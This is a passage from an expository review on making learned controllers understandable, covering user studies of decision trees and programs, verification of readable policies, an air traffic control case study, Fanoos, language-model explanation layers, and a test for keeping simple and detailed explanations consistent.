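| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | About 3,800 people in total | Predict a price model and find its faults | Better prediction of a small visible model, worse correction of large errors | – |

None of the experiments on controllers asked people to find or repair a planted fault, which is a serious gap because engineers want readable policies largely for those two tasks. The seven developers in Wu and colleagues' study did look for altered driving decisions, but with a different kind of explanation. In the temporal logic experiments, people looked for flaws in a specification and often missed them.

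No participant in the four controller experiments was identified as a working control engineer, pilot, certifier or accident investigator. In the driving experiment, 46 of the 231 participants rated themselves as having some experience of computer science, but this is weak evidence about their jobs. No published study measured whether a tree, rule list or program changed a certification decision. Companies may have run such tests privately, but a certifier can't rely on unpublished results.

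### What people prefer and what helps them

In the driving experiment, participants predicted the car's behavior better with the tree, but they rated the simplified text as significantly more useful. Asking users which explanation they liked would therefore have led to the wrong choice, although most developers would find that easier than measuring what an explanation does for users.

However, the preference for text was narrower than the paper's summary suggests. The questionnaire measured usefulness, ease of use, attitude, intention to use and trust, but Tambwekar and Gombolay report a significant difference between text and tree only for usefulness. Participants rated the program lower for ease of use than any other format, and one called it "functionally useless". Trust in the explanations did not differ significantly between formats.

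The ratings in Minecraft were misleading in a different way. People rated the robot with the full tree as more intelligent than the robot with no explanation, although the two were programmed identically. They also felt closer to it and reported a better working relationship with it. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, but the tree made neither group faster. Participants who saw only the tree that chose the robot's actions also reported more trust with the tree than without an explanation.

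So people undervalued the tree in one experiment and overvalued it in the other. No fixed adjustment to users' ratings would correct both errors, so developers have to measure performance on the task itself.

Preference still matters, because operators may ignore an explanation they dislike. One participant in the driving experiment preferred to rely on the video and disregarded the text. Tambwekar and Gombolay therefore want explanations that suit the individual. They cite a study in which people wrongly followed a system less often when it chose explanations based on both preference and performance than when it chose them based on preference alone.

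People also rated the explained system more favourably if they had seen the car reach the finish line than if they had seen it crash, though both videos used the same policy. The video made no significant difference to how well they could use the explanation. A successful demonstration might therefore improve users' opinions of an explanation without improving their understanding.

### Why the results differ

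Time pressure is probably an important reason why a tree improved prediction in both settings but did not speed up the work. In the driving experiment, people could study the tree before choosing an answer, while in Minecraft, reading it took time away from building. But the two experiments also differed in their tasks, policies and participants, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

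Different kinds of expertise mattered in the two studies. The fast Minecraft players knew the task well and did worse with explanations. In the driving experiment, computer science experience helped with the notation, and people who had more of it did better with trees and programs relative to text. Someone may easily have one kind of expertise without the other. A process engineer who knows an extruder well might never have read a program, and a software developer who can read the program might not recognize a dangerous pressure in it.

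That makes it hard to predict how working engineers would perform. They would know the physical system, so they might gain little from an explanation of ordinary behaviour. But they would also recognise strange behaviour, and a decision tree could help them find the reason for it. The experiments cover only explanations of ordinary behaviour.

All four controller experiments used inputs with a clear meaning, such as the angle of a pole or the position of another car. Such inputs probably helped people a great deal, but none of the experiments tested this by giving people the same tree with and without meaningful names. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* comes fairly close to such a test, because only some participants saw a picture of the traffic alongside the policy. By contrast, the policies in *ReShap* use 16 features that a network extracts from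 the image, much like the Ms. Pac-Man tree described earlier.

How a tree's size affects people's understanding is another open question. The trees in Minecraft had four leaves each and the driving tree had eight, so the results don't show how people would cope with a tree as large as VIPER's for the running robot. Paleja and colleagues did not vary the size of their trees and recommend doing so in future work. Their comparison of one tree with two offers limited evidence, with experts working faster when they had only one.

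### What a machine can do with a readable policy

Defenders of trees, rules and programs have another argument, which doesn't depend on people understanding them. Software can search such a policy, check it and change part of it, even if nobody reads the whole thing. Part of a lunar lander's policy, which appears in both papers on trees with formulas in their leaves, shows how this works. When the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 metres per second and the angular velocity is above zero, the commands are

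main engine = 2.1θ + 0.2

side engines = 9.8θ − 0.5,

where θ is the lander's angle.

Suppose an engineer wants to know the possible range of the main engine's command when θ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The formula is linear, so its extreme values, −0.22 and 0.62, occur at the two ends of this range. The same calculation works for every other leaf, so a tree with eight leaves needs eight calculations. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* states that the time needed to verify the robustness of such a tree grows linearly. For neural networks, the corresponding problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

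This advantage is real, but the calculation covers only single commands, not the closed loop.

Researchers have tested machine checking on actual policies, including the tree that Bastani and colleagues repaired and verified for Pong, a small game. There is less evidence on editing. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* lists changing a threshold as a practical use of its trees, and Bastani and colleagues edited one of their own trees. In both cases, the evidence comes from people who knew the policy well. No participant in the experiments above had to edit anything, so it is unknown whether an engineer who receives an unfamiliar tree can correct one fault without causing another. A threshold near the top of a tree affects every branch below it. If an engineer raises one to make a car brake earlier behind a lorry, the car may also start braking on an empty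 road.

The defence also depends on deploying the tree itself, which seems feasible for some driving tasks. In a task with 19 inputs on a simulated stretch of I-94 in Michigan, a tree with four leaves and two inputs per formula earned a higher average reward than any of three networks. The tree had no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes in ten test runs.

Other trees on the same highway were less safe. One had four leaves and only one input per formula, which makes it easier to read, but it attempted 30 unsafe lane changes in its ten runs. Another, with two leaves, attempted 14. These counts include attempts to move into a lane that doesn't exist, such as turning left from the leftmost lane. An engineer could use a computer to check every leaf for that fault instead of waiting for it to appear in a test. Ten runs without an incident are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with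 an incident in up to 26% of runs.

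## Can one explanation serve every audience?

An engineer can use a computer to check a decision tree for driving that has four leaves, but a passenger may only want to know why the car just changed lanes. Developers of a learned controller can give everyone the same readable object or prepare a different explanation for each audience. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, sets out this choice in a case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*.

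### One recommended turn

The agent is a real research system from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs air traffic control for aircraft crossing UK airspace. Its small network has two hidden layers of 64 units and about 8,320 parameters. Researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for keeping aircraft apart and close to their routes without issuing too many instructions. So far it has run only in simulation. The case study is set in a hypothetical near-future trial, in which the agent recommends instructions for one London sector to an air traffic controller, who can accept, change or reject them.

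*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with such an agent in an artificial sector with one or two aircraft. When two aircraft flew at the same height, the network received four inputs for each: the turns needed to face the next two points on its route, its distance from the centre of the route, and the time since the last instruction. It also received the direction and distance from the first aircraft to the second. The network could choose only small turns, and a program around it combined a burst of them into one instruction, so "Turn left 30 degrees" could come from three turns of 10 degrees.

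Suppose aircraft B is 12 nautical miles to the right of aircraft A, and the agent recommends turning A left by 30 degrees. The supervising controller has seconds to ask why A should turn, why now and why by 30 degrees. A contrastive answer, modelled on an example in the case study, would be that B is closing from the right, and that the agent would not have recommended a turn if B had been five miles further away. This answers the first two questions but doesn't explain the 30 degrees, because the network chose a small left turn three times and then stopped. A better answer to the third question might be that a 20-degree turn would have brought the two aircraft within the five-mile minimum, which someone can find out by simulating the smaller turn.

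A developer who finds the turn too sharp would ask which part of the reward favoured it, how much future reward the agent predicted and how certain that prediction was. A second network, the critic, estimates future reward, but gives one number for all the objectives together. If that number falls from 50 to 35 when B appears, the drop may reflect an expected conflict or merely a long detour. To tell these apart, the developer would need a separate estimate for each objective, as in reward decomposition. According to the case study, nobody has yet established how the critic's estimates relate to safety margins.

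Developers can measure a network's certainty by the entropy of its choice, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each action. With five actions, a network that gives one of them a probability of 0.96 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.22. If it gives a left and a right turn 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. The higher value suggests less certainty about what to do, even though both turns may be safe.

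A regulator would care less about this one turn than about whether the agent meets the standards for human controllers. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) bases an assessment on the regulator-certified course for trainee controllers, and expert instructors take part in the evaluation. The simulator in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) lets qualified controllers watch, interrupt and replay an agent's work. The regulator would also want records of how the developers chose the reward, what traffic they trained the agent on and which version of the network was running.

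Such an assessment shows what the agent does, but an instructor can also ask a human trainee, "Why did you do that?" The case study leaves open what would count as an answer from a network. It is also inconsistent about the assessment, describing the agent as having passed it but later including a discussion question about whether such an agent should take it at all. Methods for explaining the agent are still under investigation, so the answers above are candidates that nobody has tested in a trial.

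### One object or several layers

Suppose engineers replaced the network with a decision tree, and one leaf recommended turning A left by 30 degrees if B is within 14 miles on the right. The human controller could read that path, the developer could change the 14-mile threshold, and the regulator could have a computer check every leaf. If they disagreed about the turn, they could all point to the same rule, which would be especially useful after an accident.

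But from the leaf alone, the controller couldn't tell what would happen if A turned right instead. The developer couldn't tell why training had put the threshold at 14 miles, and the regulator couldn't tell whether 14 miles is enough in all permitted traffic. Everyone can refer to a single readable object, but it isn't a complete explanation for any of them.

Layered explanations can answer these questions separately. According to the case study, the three audiences may need entirely different methods, not just longer or shorter versions of one explanation. But the layers may disagree. The controller's screen might give B as the reason for the turn, while the developer's attribution ranks distance from the route first and the regulator's file states that separation always takes priority. If A and B later came too close, nobody would know which explanation to believe. Letting users adjust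 the level of detail, as EASA proposes, carries the same risk if different methods produce the short and long versions. Leue's bachelor's thesis, *Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study* (2025), lists 77 requirements for self-explaining systems, including both adaptable complexity and consistent information.

### Fanoos: one analysis at several levels of detail

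*Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) derives explanations at different levels of abstraction by analyzing the network itself. The user asks a question in predefined terms, such as "When do you move at low speed?", and can then request a more or less abstract answer. Someone must first supply the range of every input and output and a library of exactly defined predicates. For example, "high" might mean the top 10% of recorded values.

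Fanoos then works as follows:

1. It covers the possible inputs with boxes. A box gives a range for each input.
2. For each box, it calculates a range that is certain to contain every output the network can produce there.
3. It discards boxes whose output range rules out the behaviour in question, splits the others into two or three, and repeats this until the boxes are small enough.
4. It looks for predicates that are true throughout each remaining box, preferring those that stop being true just outside it. If none fits, it prints the box's numerical ranges.
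5. It selects predicates that together cover all the boxes, removes redundant ones, and sorts the resulting conditions by how much of the region they cover.
6. If the user wants a more abstract answer, it repeats the process with settings that produce larger boxes. For a less abstract answer, it uses smaller ones.

The tiny network from the Reluplex example, with h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − a) and u = h₁ − h₂, shows how the boxes work. Here a is the pole's lean to the right, b is how fast it is turning that way, and a negative u is a push to the left. Suppose someone asks when the network pushes left, for a from 0.2 to 1 and b from 0 to 0.2. Over this whole box, h₁ lies between 0.2 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.3, so u lies between −0.1 and 1.2. A left push is possible, so Fanoos has to split the box. To keep the example simple, it splits only the range of a, always in half. When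 a is between 0.6 and 1, u is at least 0.6, so Fanoos discards that half. Two more splits leave only the box with a between 0.2 and 0.3.

If the library calls the range from 0.2 to 0.6 "leaning right" and the range from 0.2 to 0.3 "leaning slightly right", Fanoos can give the first as the abstract answer and the second as the detailed one. Both are certain to include every state in which the network pushes left. But the network pushes left only when 2a + b is less than 0.5, which is true in about 3% of the larger box and 12.5% of the smaller one. So the answers mean that the network pushes left only when the pole leans right, not that it pushes left whenever the pole leans right. An operator who used the abstract answer to predict the next push would nearly always be wrong.

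The guarantee also depends on the wording of the question. If the user asks what the controller "usually" does, Fanoos relies on sampling instead of proof. It can then include a region after finding the behaviour there just once, although most people would expect "usually" to mean more than that.

Bayani and Mitsch demonstrated Fanoos on a trained network that balances a double pendulum, two poles joined end to end on a cart. The network had seven inputs, and the library contained 78 predicates. One condition in a printed answer was that the first pole's angle and its rate of change are near normal, the second pole's angle is high and its rate of change low, and the cart's velocity is low. This condition covered about 12% of the region that answered the question, and the three printed conditions together covered at most 26%. The reader would also have to look up whether a "low" velocity means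 the cart is moving slowly or fast to the left.

They then automatically generated more than 130 conversations about either the pendulum or a model of computer usage, with random questions and requests to change the level of abstraction. For the pendulum, a request for more abstraction simplified the answer as intended, removing a median of 2.5 alternative conditions and 4.5 named predicates.

Most of the answers' vocabulary also changed. For the pendulum, a median of only about 6% of all the predicates in the answers before and after a change appeared in both. Bayani and Mitsch reasonably take this as evidence that Fanoos does more than add or delete phrases. But an engineer with the detailed answer and an operator with the abstract one would share hardly any terms, which would make it hard for them to discuss the controller.

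No people took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether anyone found the new level more suitable or understood the controller better. Fanoos also describes the network's commands in single states, not the pendulum's resulting motion.

### Language models as the outer layer

Recent systems put a language model between the user and the technical explanation. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a learned controller of four connected water tanks. The controller sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the two lower tanks at their target levels. One language-model agent chooses a tool that fits the user's question, and another describes the resulting charts in words. Three more write, check and debug any code the tools need. The tools can compute Shapley attributions, estimate the future reward for each objective, or simulate what would have happened under different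 commands.

The simulated alternatives let engineers ask questions in the way they might talk about tuning a PID controller. If someone asks for more "conservative" behaviour, the system replaces the original commands aₜ with

a′ₜ = a′ₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − a′ₜ₋₁),

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the controller raises a pump from 2 to 5 volts and α is 0.3. The conservative version goes to 2.9 volts, then 3.53, and so on, and the simulator shows how the water levels respond.

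Kim and colleagues tested whether the system chose the right type of tool for 90 questions. With GPT-4.1, it chose correctly 97.5% of the time with worked examples in the prompt and 96.6% without them. They also made ten requests for a completely different controller, such as one that only switches the pumps on and off, and repeated the set seven times. The debugging agent reduced the number of failures.

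Neither test measured whether the final explanation is correct. The agent that checks for errors examines the generated code, not the explanation the user reads. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations on a few examples and did not test them with users. They also instructed the language model to relate its explanations to how the tanks work. This makes the text more useful to a process engineer, but the model may add a plausible physical reason that the attribution doesn't support. One developer interviewed by Wu and colleagues suspected this kind of error when a tool gave a traffic light as the reason for a car's acceleration.

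*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* fits fuzzy rules to the controller at four scales: a single state, its neighbourhood, a larger region and the whole state space. One language-model agent chooses the scale based on the user's question, and another writes a report from the rules and a score for each input's importance.

The tests again evaluate the components underlying the text. Near 50 starting states of an inverted pendulum, the typical error in the command was about 103 for the rules covering the whole state space and 2.5 for the local rules. For comparison, forces reach about 21,000. For a small wheeled robot controlled by a neural network, the local rules accounted for 74% to 80% of the variation in the command. Five small language models chose the right scale for 94.5% to 100% of 1,000 test questions. The paper's "simulated user" is an imaginary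 engineer, and no real users took part.

### A test for consistent layers

Every claim in the simple layer should follow from the detailed one. If D stands for all the statements in the detailed layer and c for a claim in the simple layer, it must be impossible for D to be true and c false. The developer can check this in four steps:

1. Divide the simple explanation into separate claims.
2. Express each claim in the terms of the detailed layer. If this is impossible, the claim adds something that the detailed layer doesn't support.
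3. Search for a case in which the detailed layer is true and the claim is false.
4. If there is one, correct the claim or remove it.

The wheeled robot provides a good exercise. It has to steer round an obstacle with the target behind it, and nine fuzzy rules describe how sharply it turns. In the table, a low angle means that the target or obstacle is nearly straight ahead:

| | Obstacle angle low | Obstacle angle medium | Obstacle angle high |
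|---|---|---|---|
| Target angle low | 0.3402 | 0.3604 | 0.2902 |
| Target angle medium | 0.3544 | 0.2648 | 0.2358 |
| Target angle high | 0.2456 | 0.1946 | 0.2166 |

Under the rules, the robot turns more sharply when the obstacle angle is low than when it is high, whatever the target angle. The paper's supplement makes a slightly stronger claim, that lower obstacle angles "consistently" lead to sharper turns, but this is true only in the middle row, where the target angle is medium. When the target angle is low, the robot turns more sharply for a medium obstacle angle than for a low one. When the target angle is high, it turns more sharply for a high obstacle angle than for a medium one.

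The supplement also gives an example of a short summary that a language model could write, according to which the robot is "primarily reacting to obstacle direction". But the importance scores are 0.0740 for the obstacle's direction and 0.0708 for the target's. A longer report written by a language model describes them as nearly equal, so the two texts disagree. The rules even suggest the opposite of the short summary. Going from a low to a high target angle reduces the turn by 0.111 on average, while the same change in obstacle angle reduces it by only 0.066. (These are rough comparisons, because each number in the table is an average over many states.)

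The summary also mentions "strong avoidance rules", but the rules cover only how sharply the robot turns, so a robot that turned towards the obstacle could produce the same nine numbers. The word "avoidance" may well be right, because the recorded path shows that the robot went round the obstacle, but the developer would have to add that path to the detailed layer to support it.

These errors would probably do little harm here, but they show how easily a fluent summary can include claims the rules don't support, even in an example chosen to teach engineers how to use the method.

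If the detailed layer is internally consistent and every simple layer passes this test against it, the simple layers can't contradict one another, so the developer doesn't have to compare every pair of explanations. For this reason, I think a shared detailed layer with several simpler ones is a better design than a single explanation or a set of unrelated ones.

An explanation can pass the test and still be false, because the detailed layer may be unfaithful to the controller. A summary can also pass easily while leaving out everything important, so someone still has to check that it contains what its reader needs to make a decision.

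For the turn in the London sector, the detailed layer could be the network, the program that combines its small turns, and a record of the inputs. The controller's explanation included the claim that the agent would not have recommended a turn if B had been five miles further away. To test this, a developer should move B in the simulator, recalculate all the inputs and run the agent again. Changing only the input for the distance between the aircraft could create an impossible situation, because B's position also affects its distance from its own route.

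The developer should also test the claim that A should turn because B is closing. In the experiments by Carvell and colleagues, the network received B's direction and distance but not its closing speed. The test is a case where B is in the same place but flying away. If the agent still recommends the turn, B's closing can't be the reason. One turn can't establish the regulator's claim that separation always takes priority. The developer would need a proof covering all permitted traffic, or would have to make a weaker claim based on a sample.

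All these checks depend on the recorded inputs. According to the case study, live radar and flight-plan data may be delayed or incomplete, with no obvious sign to the controller or the agent. If the data placed B 12 miles away when it was really 8, the controller, the developer and the regulator could all receive explanations that agree with one another but give the wrong distance.
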